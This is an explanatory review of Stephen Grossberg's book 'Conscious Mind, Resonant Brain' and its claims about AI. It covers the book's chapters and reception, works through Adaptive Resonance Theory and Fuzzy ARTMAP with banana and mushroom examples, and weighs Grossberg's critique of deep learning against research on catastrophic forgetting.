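# Stephen Grossberg's "Conscious Mind, Resonant Brain" and its claims about artificial intelligence

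## The book, its main ideas and its reception

*Conscious Mind, Resonant Brain: How Each Brain Makes a Mind* is a book by Stephen Grossberg, an American theorist of neural networks, about how the activity of nerve cells gives rise to seeing, hearing, learning, feeling and acting. Oxford University Press published it in May 2021 as an illustrated volume of about 760 pages, priced at $35. It brings together more than fifty years of Grossberg's models. Most of the book concerns brains, but the publisher also promises solutions to problems in machine learning "that provide a blueprint for autonomously intelligent algorithms and robots".

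Grossberg dates his first neural network to 1957, when he was a 17-year-old freshman at Dartmouth College. He earned a doctorate in mathematics at Rockefeller University and became a full professor at Boston University in 1975. On his web page, he lists himself as founding president of the International Neural Network Society and founding editor of the journal *Neural Networks*.

The word "blueprint" comes from the publisher's sales copy, which Grossberg forwarded in an email of 1 April 2021 headed *My Magnum Opus about how our brains make our minds*. In his own note above that copy, he wrote only that the book "has implications for" technologies that emulate their human users and so get on with them harmoniously. The publisher's flyer, which INNS (2021), the society Grossberg founded, sent out with its May newsletter, describes the book as a "computational foundation" for the next generation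 of algorithms, devices and mobile agents. Calling the book a blueprint is a much stronger claim than saying it has implications, because an engineer can build from a blueprint. Grossberg calls the thing to be built autonomous adaptive intelligence, meaning a system that learns by itself, in real time, in a changing world.

### The ideas behind the models

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and sends out its own, and the network learns by changing the strengths of its connections. In most commercial AI the units are just convenient arithmetic, but Grossberg's units represent cells, or populations of cells, in particular parts of the brain, and he writes equations for how their activity changes from moment to moment. He argues in *Towards A Unified Theory of Mind and Brain* that a few basic equations and modules, combined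 in different ways, can model the different kinds of intelligence.

The foundational equations date from 1968 and 1969. They describe memory at three speeds, as Grossberg (2021) recounts in a commentary for the journal *Cognitive Neuroscience*. When someone glances at a stranger's face, cells in the visual system become active and stay active for a moment after the glance ends. This fast-changing activity is the short-term memory trace. The connections among the active cells also change in strength. That change is the long-term memory trace, which can last for years and makes the face look familiar the next time. The medium-term trace changes at a speed between these two. A connection uses up its chemical transmitter as it carries signals, so it weakens for a while and then recovers.

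In this scheme, the connections that carry signals also hold the network's knowledge, so there is no separate memory for a processor to consult. New learning therefore has to alter the same connections that hold old learning. If those connections change easily, the network learns fast but may overwrite earlier learning, and if they resist change, it can hardly learn anything new. Grossberg calls this the stability-plasticity dilemma. Engineers call the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on new material catastrophic forgetting. In an article on learning and consciousness, Grossberg (1999) framed the dilemma as a question of how people go on learning throughout life.

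Grossberg's answer is Adaptive Resonance Theory (ART), which he introduced in 1976 and developed with Gail Carpenter and others. Very roughly, the network learns from an input only when the input and a learned expectation match well enough to reinforce each other. Grossberg calls this sustained state "resonance", which explains the "resonant brain" of the title. The "conscious mind" refers to his further hypothesis that all conscious states are resonant states.

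A newcomer also needs the idea of complementary computing. Grossberg argues that the brain works through pairs of systems, each of which computes what the other cannot. His standard example is the perception of a shape. One system finds the edges by joining fragments of contour across gaps, working along the line of the edge, and it gives the same result whether the figure is lighter or darker than its background. The other fills in colour and brightness. Its signal has to spread in every direction until an edge stops it, and it must preserve the difference between light and dark. No single circuit can have both sets of properties, so the brain needs two that interact.

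A second pairing, which matters more for machines, appears in a review of attention in which Grossberg (2021) contrasts the laws of perception and cognition with those of space and movement. It is useful to remember a face for decades, but the learned relation between a command to the arm and the hand's final position must be forgotten and relearned as the arm grows. A child who kept the old calibration would miss when reaching for a cup. If this is right, a designer could not apply one solution to the stability-plasticity dilemma throughout a robot, and a brain-based machine would have to combine different kinds of parts. Apart from the algorithms, this is about as concrete as the "blueprint" gets.

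### The seventeen chapters

*Stephen Grossberg's Magnum Opus Explores How Our Brains Make Our Minds* (BU Today, 2021) quotes Grossberg's description of the book as a "nontechnical overview of my lifetime of work with over 100 collaborators", told as a series of stories. The bookseller Wisepress lists all the chapters of *Conscious Mind, Resonant Brain*. The first is an overview, and the second covers history, including the split between physics and psychology when theories of the brain were beginning.

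Vision takes up the most space, with six chapters. In chapter 3, the most accessible of them, Grossberg treats visual reality as a kind of useful illusion and illustrates this with paintings. Chapter 4 covers the mechanisms by which the brain completes boundaries, fills in surfaces and separates a figure from its ground. In chapter 6 he asks how a brain learns that many different views belong to one object while the eyes keep moving. He proposes that attention spreads over the object's surface and that, while it stays there, the brain links each new view to the same category. Chapter 7 covers how objects and scenes persist as the world changes, and chapter 8 covers motion, which he pairs with form as another example of complementary laws. Chapter 11 covers depth and why a flat picture looks deep.

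Chapter 5 contains the core of the learning theory. Its subtitle runs from "vigilant conscious awareness to autism, amnesia, and Alzheimer's disease". Vigilance here is the setting in ART that determines how closely an input must match an existing category before joining it. In Grossberg's account of autism, vigilance stays too high, so the person learns categories that are too narrow. He treats mental disorders in general as lying on a continuum with normal behaviour, so one model has to account for both.

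Chapter 10 is about the cerebral cortex, whose cells are arranged in layers throughout. Grossberg proposes that one basic layered circuit, with pathways running up, down and sideways, can support many kinds of intelligence with small changes. He calls this laminar computing. Grossberg (2021), in *A Canonical Laminar Neocortical Circuit*, sets out the same proposal for specialists. In the slides of a conference keynote, Grossberg (2020) pointed to three models that share the design, one each for three-dimensional vision, speech and cognition, and called them "An Existence Proof!" They do prove that one circuit design can yield models of three faculties. Experiments are needed to test whether the cortex works that way, and the models don't establish whether a machine built that way would perform well.

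In chapter 12, Grossberg moves from seeing and reaching to hearing and speaking. He links them through the "circular reaction" of infancy, in which a baby babbles, hears the result, and learns which movements make which sounds, much as it learns to reach by watching its own hand. The chapter also covers streaming (following one voice among several), working memory for sequences, and number.

Chapters 13 to 15 cover how emotion regulates motivation, attention and choice, how plans and feelings in the prefrontal cortex together direct action towards valued goals, and how the brain times its learning. These chapters matter a great deal to Grossberg's ideas about autonomous machines, but he has said that the book only "lightly sketched" his work on reinforcement learning and motivation. He made the remark to Steve Byrnes, who had built a partly different account of the same circuits, in a thread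 about the book on the forum of Numenta, a company that builds AI on theories of the cortex. Grossberg's journal articles treat the work in full.

Chapters 9 and 16 cover navigation. Chapter 9 deals with tracking a moving target and steering past obstacles. Chapter 16 deals with learning maps, and its subtitle includes the phrase "grid, place, and time cells to autonomous mobile agents". Grid cells and place cells are neurons in and near the hippocampus that fire according to where an animal is; grid cells fire at points that form a hexagonal pattern. When Grossberg's model is given realistic paths of a rat exploring a space, it learns both kinds of cell, and they match recordings from young rats. His publication list also includes SOVEREIGN, a 2008 system that learned to find its way to a reward in a virtual-reality maze, and a 2012 controller for reaching around obstacles that ran on real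 robots. Both are working demonstrations, but they are small compared with the promised blueprint.

In the last and most sweeping chapter, Grossberg argues that brains share a "universal developmental code" with all living tissue, and that similar laws govern networks of interacting cells from the simplest organisms upwards. Closer To Truth's *Grossberg's Adaptive Resonance Theory*, an outside summary, states more plainly that the laws of short-term activation and long-term memory recur throughout biology, in physically different forms.

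Artificial intelligence has a small place in the table of contents. Apart from chapter 16, it appears in the subtitle of chapter 10, "Towards a unified theory of biological and artificial intelligence", and in the preface, whose subtitle ends with the word "technology". Much of the detailed case is in companion papers from 2020 and 2021. In one of these, an invited article for an engineering journal, Grossberg (2021) gives the best reason for thinking that a theory of brains might carry over to machines. He says that ART follows from a thought experiment about how any system could correct its own errors in a changing world. That problem is not specific to neurons, so if the derivation holds, a robot facing it could use the same solution. Grossberg also summarises the thought experiment in the book, where he describes its premises as familiar facts from daily life.

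BU Today quotes a passage from the book in which Grossberg writes, "Our brains are not digital computers!" He says that many people in AI once thought the brain was designed like one but that very few believe it now, and he adds that "what we are not does not teach us what we are". He is denying that the brain runs stored programs, not that a digital computer can simulate a brain circuit. He and his colleagues have simulated their models on computers for decades.

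### Reception

Most of the published praise for *Conscious Mind, Resonant Brain* (2021) is advance praise, which publishers gather before a book appears. Grossberg's April email included 18 such endorsements, and Booktopia's page for the book has several more. Karl Friston of University College London, a leading theorist of the brain, wrote that anyone who claims to be first at something in AI should add "with the exception of Stephen Grossberg". György Buzsáki, a neuroscientist at New York University, wrote that he had always wished Grossberg would present his many papers as a coherent whole, and that the book does so. Wolf Singer of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research admired how Grossberg sets neural mechanisms within cognitive psychology.

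At least one of these tributes comes from a collaborator. Luiz Pessoa of the University of Maryland, who called the book "a true masterpiece", co-wrote a 1998 paper on visual texture with Grossberg. The tributes also mostly praise a theory of the brain. The only endorser from an AI laboratory, Michael Mozer of Google Brain, praised the account of mind and consciousness but did not mention machines. Friston's line is about AI, but it concerns who had the ideas first, not whether anyone can build a trustworthy robot from them. Morris Hirsch, a mathematician at Berkeley, wrote that experiments had verified the models' predictions "in many cases", but he meant predictions about biological behaviour.

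The book is more accessible than Grossberg's papers, but several endorsers warned that it is still demanding. The publisher calls it "accessibly written", and Singer thought a non-expert could follow the language. Bruce McNaughton, a neuroscientist at Irvine, agreed that Grossberg had made a genuine attempt to tell a simple story with little mathematics, but warned that the book "will take considerable dedication to assimilate". Michael Gazzaniga, of Santa Barbara, said it was "not for the faint of heart". Peter Killeen of Arizona State University advised anyone but an adept, "Don't read Grossberg in the original," and recommended starting with this overview before turning to the journals. He thought it would suit a seminar in which each student picks one problem and explains the relevant module to the class.

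Ordinary readers had much the same experience. One member of the Numenta forum, who had read Grossberg for years, called the book very worthwhile, "but still a project", partly because Grossberg had settled on many of his terms before the rest of the field chose different ones. Another complained of having to jump back and forth in such a heavy volume. A saved copy of the Goodreads page for *Conscious Mind, Resonant Brain* shows 26 ratings, 18 of them five stars. The longest comment there is by Sai Gaddam, who studied Grossberg's papers as a doctoral student and compares the neglect of his work to that of James Clerk Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, which went largely unnoticed for twenty years. The one substantial complaint comes from Andrej Drapal, who thought the book excellent on perception but found that Grossberg "completely avoids discussing the conceptual mind". That seems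 too strong, since the book has a chapter on planning and the prefrontal cortex. But the book does concentrate heavily on vision, so an AI designer interested in abstract reasoning will find less of it useful than one interested in vision.

Independent assessments are scarcer. C. L. Iwema reviewed the book for *CHOICE*, a magazine that advises academic libraries on what to buy. In the passage that booksellers reprint, Iwema opens by asking whether humans can create technology that matches or surpasses biological intelligence, and calls the book a "magnum opus covering 60 years of research". A search found neither the full text of that review nor any long review in a scholarly journal.

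The book also won the Association of American Publishers' 2022 PROSE award for neuroscience (PROSE Awards, *2022 Winners*, 2022). This was one of several dozen category awards; the higher prize for the biological and life sciences went to Lawrence Gostin's *Global Health Security*. The judges are publishing professionals, librarians and medical professionals, according to MIT News (*MIT Press publications win PROSE category awards*, 2022). Their decision is good evidence that the book is a distinguished piece of scholarly publishing, but weak evidence that its equations are correct.

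Grossberg faced more searching questions on the podcast Brain Inspired, in the episode *BI 115 Steve Grossberg* of 2 October 2021. The host, Paul Middlebrooks, talked with him for well over an hour and asked him questions from Buzsáki, the neurologist John Krakauer and Jay McClelland. McClelland was a good choice because he helped found the rival school of neural-network modelling that trains networks by back propagation, the method behind deep learning. His question and the discussion around it took about twelve minutes, far more than either of the others. The episode's published running order covers consciousness, vision, method and careers, but has no heading for AI.

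The fullest academic response so far is a special issue of the journal *Information*, dedicated to Grossberg and edited by Birgitta Dresp-Langley and Pessoa. Pessoa had already endorsed the book, and Dresp-Langley has written four papers with Grossberg since 1997, so both editors are sympathetic to him. Their call for contributions, *The Resonant Brain*, built the issue around the 2021 book and repeated the publisher's "blueprint" sentence almost word for word, but softened "the most important pioneer" to "among the pioneers". The articles were peer reviewed and range from *The Grossberg Code* (Dresp-Langley, 2023), on ART as a universal account of biological learning, to work on visual illusions and attention to pitch. A 262-page book reprint, also called *The Resonant Brain*, appeared in 2025.

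The *Editorial to the Special Issue* (Dresp-Langley and Pessoa, 2025), written at the end of the project, is more guarded than the call. The two editors still say that mechanistic models of adaptive behaviour can help with large problems in AI and robotics. But they also see "an inevitable contradiction" in the enterprise, because neuroscientists want to know how living brains produce cognition, while AI developers want accurate predictions and mostly ignore the brain. The editors blame AI for this, and complain that its breakthroughs are often advertised as brain-inspired when they are not. An AI engineer could agree with all of this and conclude instead that those breakthroughs evidently did not need to draw on the brain.

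## How Adaptive Resonance Theory learns

In the 1980 thought experiment behind ART, Grossberg asked how a network can correct a coding error, in which an input activates the wrong category, when no single cell can detect that the error has occurred. Grossberg (2020), in *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, a companion paper published a year before the book, explains that the question matters because a mistake can enter a code while a system's interactions with the world are still simple and may show up only later, when the system needs finer distinctions. Even a perfect code would eventually go wrong because the world changes.

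### The thought experiment

Suppose a network has two layers of cells. Cells in the lower layer respond to features, such as wings or a beak, and cells in the upper layer stand for categories. The network has learned to activate a certain category cell when a robin appears. Then a bat activates the same cell. The category cell can't detect the mistake because it receives only the total of its incoming signals, which is large enough to activate it in both cases. A feature cell can't detect the mistake either, because it registers only its own feature.

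To find the error, the network has to compare the bat's features with the robin's, but the robin is no longer present. The category cell therefore has to bring back the robin's features by sending signals down to the feature cells through connections that have learned them. Grossberg calls these signals a learned expectation. The two patterns are compared in the feature layer, and a poor match reveals the error.

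The network must then drop the wrong category. But the feature layer has no record of which category cell caused the error, so the signal has to go to all of them. Grossberg (1984), in *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*, reached the same conclusion from experiments on conditioning. An animal that has learned to fear a light because a shock follows it will learn almost nothing about a tone that the experimenter later adds to the light, since the light already predicts the shock. If the strength of the shock changes when the tone is added, the animal does learn about the tone. At the moment of surprise, it can't tell which of the cues it ignored was important, so the surprise has to affect every stored representation. In the model, the surprise takes the form of a burst of arousal, which shuts off only the active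 cells because they have been using up their transmitter.

Grossberg suggests that all future autonomous devices may contain ART designs in some form. His argument depends heavily on the assumption that each cell can use only the signals that reach it. Brains have to work that way, but a programmer can store the robin's features in a table and compare them with the bat's directly. So there is a good case that a system made of parts that use only local signals needs expectations, a match test and some kind of reset, but much less reason to think that every intelligent machine must consist of such parts.

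### One learning cycle

The full circuit has a third component, the orienting system, which sends the alarm. An input excites both the feature cells and the orienting system, but the active feature cells inhibit the orienting system, so it stays inactive at first. The feature cells also send signals up to the category layer through connections that past learning has strengthened or weakened. The category cells inhibit one another, and in the simplest version the cell with the largest total input wins.

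A competition like this could in principle go on for ever, with one cell overtaking another in an endless circle. In 1983 Grossberg and Michael Cohen proved that this cannot happen in a broad class of networks that obey the equation

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢ(xᵢ) [bᵢ(xᵢ) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ dⱼ(xⱼ)].

Here xᵢ is the activity of cell i, aᵢ sets how fast it changes, bᵢ is the cell's signal to itself, and the sum collects the inhibition from competing cells. If every two cells inhibit each other with equal strength (cᵢⱼ = cⱼᵢ), a certain quantity calculated from all the activities can only fall, and the network settles into a steady state. In *Toward Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, Grossberg (2021) presents theorems of this kind as a guarantee that learning produces stable memories. But the equation holds the connection strengths cᵢⱼ fixed, so these theorems directly guarantee only that the competition ends. Whether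 the learned connections are stable depends on what happens next.

The winning category sends its expectation down to the feature layer. A feature cell that receives both the input and the expectation stays active. A cell that receives the input without the expectation stops firing. A cell that receives only the expectation becomes more sensitive but does not fire. Carpenter, Grossberg and Reynolds (1991) illustrate this last case in *ARTMAP* with the command "Look for the yellow banana", which prepares the visual system to find a banana without making the listener hallucinate one.

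When unmatched feature cells stop firing, they stop inhibiting the orienting system. Vigilance, written ρ, sets how much inhibition can be lost before the orienting system fires. It fires if the matched features make up a smaller share of the input than ρ. For an input with ten active features and a vigilance of 0.8, at least eight must match to keep the orienting system from firing.

If the match is good enough, the feature cells and the category cell resonate long enough to change the connections between them. Otherwise, the burst of arousal switches the category off, its expectation disappears, and the original feature pattern returns. The network then selects another category, and the rejected one stays off until the input ends. If every learned category fails, an unused cell takes the input. The downward connections of an unused cell all start out strong, so its expectation fits any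 pattern, and learning then prunes them.

Grossberg illustrates the effect of vigilance with a simulation he ran with Carpenter. They presented the first 20 letters of the alphabet, as patterns of black and white pixels, to ART 1, the earliest version of the algorithm. At a vigilance of 0.5, it sorted the letters into four categories, with A, B, C and D in the first. At 0.8, it formed nine categories, and C no longer shared one with A and B. At 1, each letter would get its own category.

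### Why learning only after a match protects old memories

The network searches much faster than its connections change, so the categories it tries and rejects stay almost the same. In ART 1, each category has a template of ones and zeros. When a category resonates, learning reduces its template to the features it shares with the new input. Removed features never return, so a template with ten features can change at most ten times.

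Carpenter and Grossberg tested the matching rule by removing it. They built sets of four patterns, A, B, C and D, in which A contained all the features of the other three, and presented them repeatedly in the order A, B, C, A, D. Without top-down expectations, the network put A in category 1 the first time it appeared in each round and in category 2 the second time, and its learning never stabilized. With the expectations restored, learning became stable. This is good evidence that the matching rule keeps learning stable, at least against this kind of disruption.

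"Stable" has a narrow meaning here. Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch (2019), in *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications*, define it to mean that a template never returns to a value it has left and that an endless stream of inputs produces a finite number of categories. A network can meet both conditions and still lose detail, because a template that keeps only shared features loses what was distinctive about its first member. Carpenter and colleagues point out that an input can also start to activate a different category than it did before.

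### Fuzzy ART with numbers

Fuzzy ART, which Carpenter, Grossberg and David Rosen published in 1991, extends the method to measurements on a continuous scale. Brito da Silva and colleagues call it arguably the most widely used ART model. Each input is a list a of d measurements, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The algorithm first appends the complement of each measurement, giving I = (a, 1 − a). This step, called complement coding, records the degree to which each feature is present and the degree to which it is absent. It also ensures that the entries of I always add up to d.

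Each category has a list of weights, w, as long as I. The symbol ∧ compares two lists and takes the smaller entry at each position, |x| is the sum of the entries of a list x, and α is a small positive number. The algorithm then needs three formulas:

- Choice: pick the category with the largest |I ∧ w| / (α + |w|).
- Match: accept it if |I ∧ w| / |I| is at least ρ.
- Learning: replace w with I ∧ w.

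The learning formula is the "fast" version, in which one presentation is enough. A slower version moves w only part of the way.

For example, a network might classify bananas by two measurements, yellowness and firmness, so d = 2. The first banana scores (0.2, 0.8), which is coded as I = (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2). No categories exist yet, so the network creates one with w = I.

The second banana scores (0.4, 0.7), which becomes (0.4, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3). Taking the smaller entry at each position gives I ∧ w = (0.2, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2), which adds up to 1.7. The choice value is about 1.7/2 = 0.85. An unused category, whose four weights are all 1, has a choice value of about 2/4 = 0.5, so the network tries the existing category first. Its match is also 1.7/2 = 0.85.

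At ρ = 0.8 the second banana passes and joins the category, whose weights become (0.2, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2). The first two weights are the lowest yellowness and firmness in the category. Subtracting the last two from 1 gives the highest, 0.4 and 0.8. So the category is a box that runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in yellowness and from 0.7 to 0.8 in firmness. A third banana at (0.3, 0.75) would fall inside the box and leave the weights unchanged.

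At a vigilance of ρ = 0.9, the second banana fails the test and starts its own category. The sides of a box may add up to at most d(1 − ρ), which is 0.4 at ρ = 0.8 and 0.2 at ρ = 0.9. A box around both bananas has sides that add up to 0.3, so it is within the limit at 0.8 but not at 0.9.

### Adding labels

Fuzzy ART sorts inputs into categories without using labels. Fuzzy ARTMAP connects two such networks, one for the inputs and one for the labels, through a layer that learns which input category predicts which label. Suppose the first two bananas tasted bitter. With the vigilance parameter ρ set to 0.8, the box that contains them both gives an if-then rule: if yellowness is between 0.2 and 0.4 and firmness is between 0.7 and 0.8, predict "bitter".

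Now suppose that the second banana was sweet. It still matches the first category at 0.85, above the vigilance of 0.8, so the network wrongly predicts "bitter". The error raises vigilance to just above 0.85. The match now fails, the orienting system resets the category, and the search begins again. There are no other categories to try, so the network creates one for the second banana and links it to "sweet". Vigilance falls back to 0.8 before the next input.

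This procedure, called match tracking, raises vigilance by the smallest amount that will correct the error, which keeps categories as broad as possible. Grossberg describes the result as maximising generality while minimising error. But because match tracking works on one input at a time, the network may end up with more categories than it needs.

A reader can tell from the list of boxes what each category has learned, but not always what the network would predict. A banana that falls outside every box can still get a prediction, from whichever category wins the choice and passes the match test. When boxes overlap, the choice formula decides between them.

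### The mushroom test

Carpenter and colleagues tested ARTMAP, which takes inputs of ones and zeros and preceded fuzzy ARTMAP, on a public database of 8,124 mushroom descriptions. The descriptions are hypothetical examples based on a field guide's entries for 23 species. Each lists 22 observable features, such as odour, cap shape and gill colour, and labels the mushroom edible or poisonous; 51.8% are edible. According to the guide, some poisonous species look almost exactly like edible ones.

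In the main test, the network trained on a random sample of mushrooms and then classified all the rest. The experimenters tried a baseline vigilance of 0, which forced the network to answer every time, and 0.7, which let it decline if nothing it had learned matched well enough. The table gives averages over ten runs and the range in the number of categories.

| Training sample | Correct at 0 | Categories at 0 | Correct at 0.7 | Wrong at 0.7 | No answer at 0.7 | Categories at 0.7 |
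|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 87.6% | 4–6 | 62.3% | 0.9% | 36.8% | 14–18 |
| 125 | 95.6% | 5–14 | 83.1% | 0.7% | 16.1% | 33–37 |
| 500 | 98.4% | 9–22 | 97.7% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 48–64 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 7–18 | 99.4% | 0.04% | 0.5% | 53–66 |
| 4,000 | 100% | 11–22 | 100% | 0.00% | 0.02% | 61–73 |

The higher setting is safer for deciding whether a mushroom is edible. After only 30 examples, ARTMAP gave a wrong answer less than 1% of the time at this setting, but it gave no answer for more than a third of the mushrooms and needed several times as many categories. ARTMAP also learned from fewer examples than its competitors. An earlier program called STAGGER levelled off at 95% accuracy after 1,000 examples, while ARTMAP usually reached 95% with 100 to 200.

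This was impressive for 1991, but the problem is easier than it sounds. A rule that uses only odour and spore-print colour classifies all but 48 of the 8,124 records correctly (99.41%). The database also has clean labels and features that mushroom experts had already chosen as informative. The test is good evidence of fast learning under those conditions, but it has little bearing on noisy data or raw images.

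### Limits and proposed remedies

Fuzzy ART can learn different categories from the same data if the data arrive in a different order. With a single measurement per input and ρ = 0.8, no box can be longer than 0.2. If the values 0.10, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.50 arrive in that order, they form two categories, one containing 0.10 and 0.25 and the other containing 0.35 and 0.50. If 0.25 and 0.35 arrive first, they share a box that can't stretch to include 0.10 or 0.50, so the network ends up with three categories. More data doesn't remove this dependence on order, so fuzzy ART lacks statistical consistency, the property that estimates settle on the right answer as the sample grows. *An Implementation of ARTMAP*, which documents a separate version of the program, demonstrates the same sensitivity to order in ART 1.

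The choice of training sample had a related effect on the mushroom results. Two runs with different sets of 125 mushrooms reached almost the same accuracy, 96.4% and 96.0%, but one produced nine categories and the other four, with only one in common. Another sample would have given different rules, which limits how far these categories can be read as knowledge about mushrooms.

In their survey, Brito da Silva and colleagues list input order as the first open problem and vigilance as the second. A user of fuzzy ART doesn't have to set the number of categories in advance but does have to choose the vigilance parameter, ρ, which the survey describes as just as hard. Slower learning reduces the effect of input order without removing it. TopoART, which Marko Tscherepanow introduced in 2010, links neighbouring categories into larger clusters. These clusters can keep the same shape even when the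 boxes inside them form in a different order, so this approach looks more promising.

Noise causes a different problem by increasing the number of categories. In ARTMAP with fast learning, a category permanently keeps the first label it acquires. If the second of the two bananas was really bitter but was recorded as sweet by mistake, its category stays labelled sweet. A third banana then arrives at (0.4, 0.69), correctly labelled bitter. It chooses the mislabelled category, which it matches at 0.995, and the wrong prediction raises vigilance above that value. The original bitter category would have accepted this banana at 0.8, but it now fails as well, so the network creates a third category. One wrong label has produced two unnecessary categories, and more will form if bananas keep arriving in that region.

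Complement coding removes one cause of growth in the number of categories. Learning can only lower the weights, so without the second half of the code they would shrink towards zero, and the network would keep creating new categories to replace the old ones. Several variants deal with noise directly. Distributed ART spreads the response over many categories instead of picking one winner, and TopoART includes a step that filters out noise.

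Gaussian ART replaces fuzzy ART's box with a bell-shaped distribution that has a mean, a spread and a count of members. A stray point can permanently stretch a box, but it moves the mean of a category with 100 members by only about a hundredth of the distance to that point. Gaussian ART loses some of the stability that made ART attractive, because a mean can drift away and come back, which a fuzzy ART template cannot do. Brito da Silva and colleagues describe these variants without ranking them, so their survey shows what engineers have tried but not which remedy works best.

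ART also needs useful features as input. The algorithms in this family compare an input with a template position by position, so a letter shifted a few pixels to the left can look like a different letter. Grossberg acknowledges this when he discusses the alphabet simulation, and says that in real life the visual cortex would process the letters before they reached the category layer. He has separate models of that processing. Boxes also fit poorly when features vary together, as height and weight do, because the sides of a box always run parallel to the axes. Bayesian ART can use tilted ellipses, and another variant counts some inputs more heavily than others, but both still start from measurements that someone has chosen. Deep learning gets its features from the data by correcting errors, and the survey lists the divide between error-based and match-based learning among the field's open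 problems.

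## The claim that ART is trustworthy and deep learning is not

Grossberg's case for ART as the basis of trustworthy AI depends on a comparison with deep learning, which he makes in detail in related papers. In the 2020 companion paper, he called deep learning unreliable and wrote that its predictions "cannot be trusted". In *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence* (2025), he again calls deep learning "untrustworthy", because nobody can explain its predictions, and "unreliable", because it can lose what it has learned at any point in its training. He concludes that nobody should use it for life-or-death decisions, giving medicine and finance as examples, and says that ART has neither fault.

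### Back propagation and the 17 differences

Both charges concern the way deep networks learn. Suppose a network has to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Signals pass forward through the layers until the output layer gives an answer. A teacher supplies the right answer, and the difference between the two is the error. The algorithm then has to decide how much each unit in the earlier layers contributed to the error. Back propagation calculates this with the formula

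δⱼ = f′(xⱼ) Σₖ wⱼₖ δₖ.

Here δₖ is the error signal at unit k in the next layer, wⱼₖ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit k, and f′(xⱼ) measures how sensitive unit j's output is to its input. If unit j's only outgoing connection has a strength of 0.5 and leads to a unit with an error signal of 0.2, then unit j's error signal is 0.1 times f′(xⱼ). The algorithm works back through the layers in this way and changes every connection slightly to reduce the error. The changes have to be small because removing the whole error after each mistake could overwrite earlier learning that was still correct.

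Grossberg objects to the formula's use of wⱼₖ, the strength of the connection that carries signals forward from j to k. The error travels backward, and in a brain the backward pathway would have no access to that strength. He calls this problem weight transport. It is a good objection to back propagation as a theory of brains, and Grossberg quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the method, telling Axios in 2017, "I don't think it's how the brain works." On a computer, though, every weight is in memory, where the program can read it, so weight transport has little bearing on whether anyone should trust the result.

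In 1988 Grossberg published a list of 17 differences between ART and back propagation, and he still relies on it. Many of them overlap, and five carry most of the argument:

- ART learns in real time, as events happen, while back propagation learns off-line.
- ART keeps its memories stable, while back propagation can forget catastrophically.
- ART learns when an input matches an expectation, while back propagation learns from mismatches.
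- ART can learn with or without labels, while back propagation needs the right answer for every example.
- ART attends to the features that have predicted well, while back propagation has no way to focus on them.

The last two differences apply less well to today's language models. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, so the text supplies the right answers and nobody has to label it. Most language models are also transformers, which have their own attention mechanism. Grossberg acknowledges this in the 2025 paper, but replies that transformers only pass signals forward and that ART's kind of attention also stabilizes memory. The first three differences remain, and they all concern forgetting.

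### How much deep networks forget

Back propagation does nothing to protect the weights that old tasks depend on. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, added that protection. After a network has learned task A, their method estimates how much each weight matters to it. While the network learns task B, the method minimizes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

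L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θ*ᵢ is its value after task A, and Fᵢ is its importance to task A. The number λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The second term pulls each weight back towards its old value, and pulls harder on the weights that are more important to task A.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested the method on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. The network learned a series of these tasks with only a modest rise in errors. When they held every connection equally firmly to its old value, the network could not learn the second task properly. They then trained an agent on ten Atari games, where human-level play on all ten would earn the maximum total score of 10. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, because learning each new game damaged what the agent had learned about the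 others. With the new method, it learned several games. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, repeated the digit experiments and also found much less forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

Grossberg replies that the method needs extensive outside supervision, calculates importance off-line from batches of data, and depends on a manually set value of λ. He is right about the off-line calculation. His point about supervision is too strong, because the Atari agent inferred which game it was playing, and telling it the game helped only modestly. Users of fuzzy ART also have to choose a vigilance setting, which is no easier than choosing λ.

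He calls such fixes "epicycles", after the extra circles that astronomers added to Ptolemy's model of the solar system, and says that Copernicus's model made them unnecessary. Copernicus was right to put the sun at the centre, but he kept epicycles, and astronomers dropped them only after Kepler introduced ellipses. A theory can therefore need such fixes even when its main idea is right.

Large language models still forget when developers train them further. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier results, including a drop of about 10% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Another study it lists found that some models got much worse while others barely changed. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025), two language models gained specialist knowledge from a series of training tasks, but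 their reasoning and reading comprehension got worse.

Grossberg describes catastrophic forgetting as a sudden collapse of "an unpredictable part" of memory, which doesn't fit the newest evidence well. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced forgetting largely to the output weights for tokens (words or pieces of words) that never occur in the new training text. A model that trains on Korean, for instance, may see few of the tokens it needs for English. Han and colleagues could rank the risk from different texts in advance by counting tokens. They then changed one constant in the training algorithm, for the output weights only, and removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in models of up to 12 billion parameters. Repairing the same weights after training recovered less than 5%, so the change has to operate during training.

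A network may retain some of the ability it seems to lose when it is trained on something new. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites experiments in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored the ability. A test score taken just after training therefore can't show whether the knowledge was erased or is still there but hidden.

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, mixing old data with the new. Kirkpatrick and colleagues accepted that a network doesn't forget if it trains on all its tasks together, but pointed out that the stored data would grow with the number of tasks. Outside developers also often don't have a model's original data. Where Han and colleagues could use replay, they combined it with their own method and removed about 80% of the forgetting in one model they trained on Korean.

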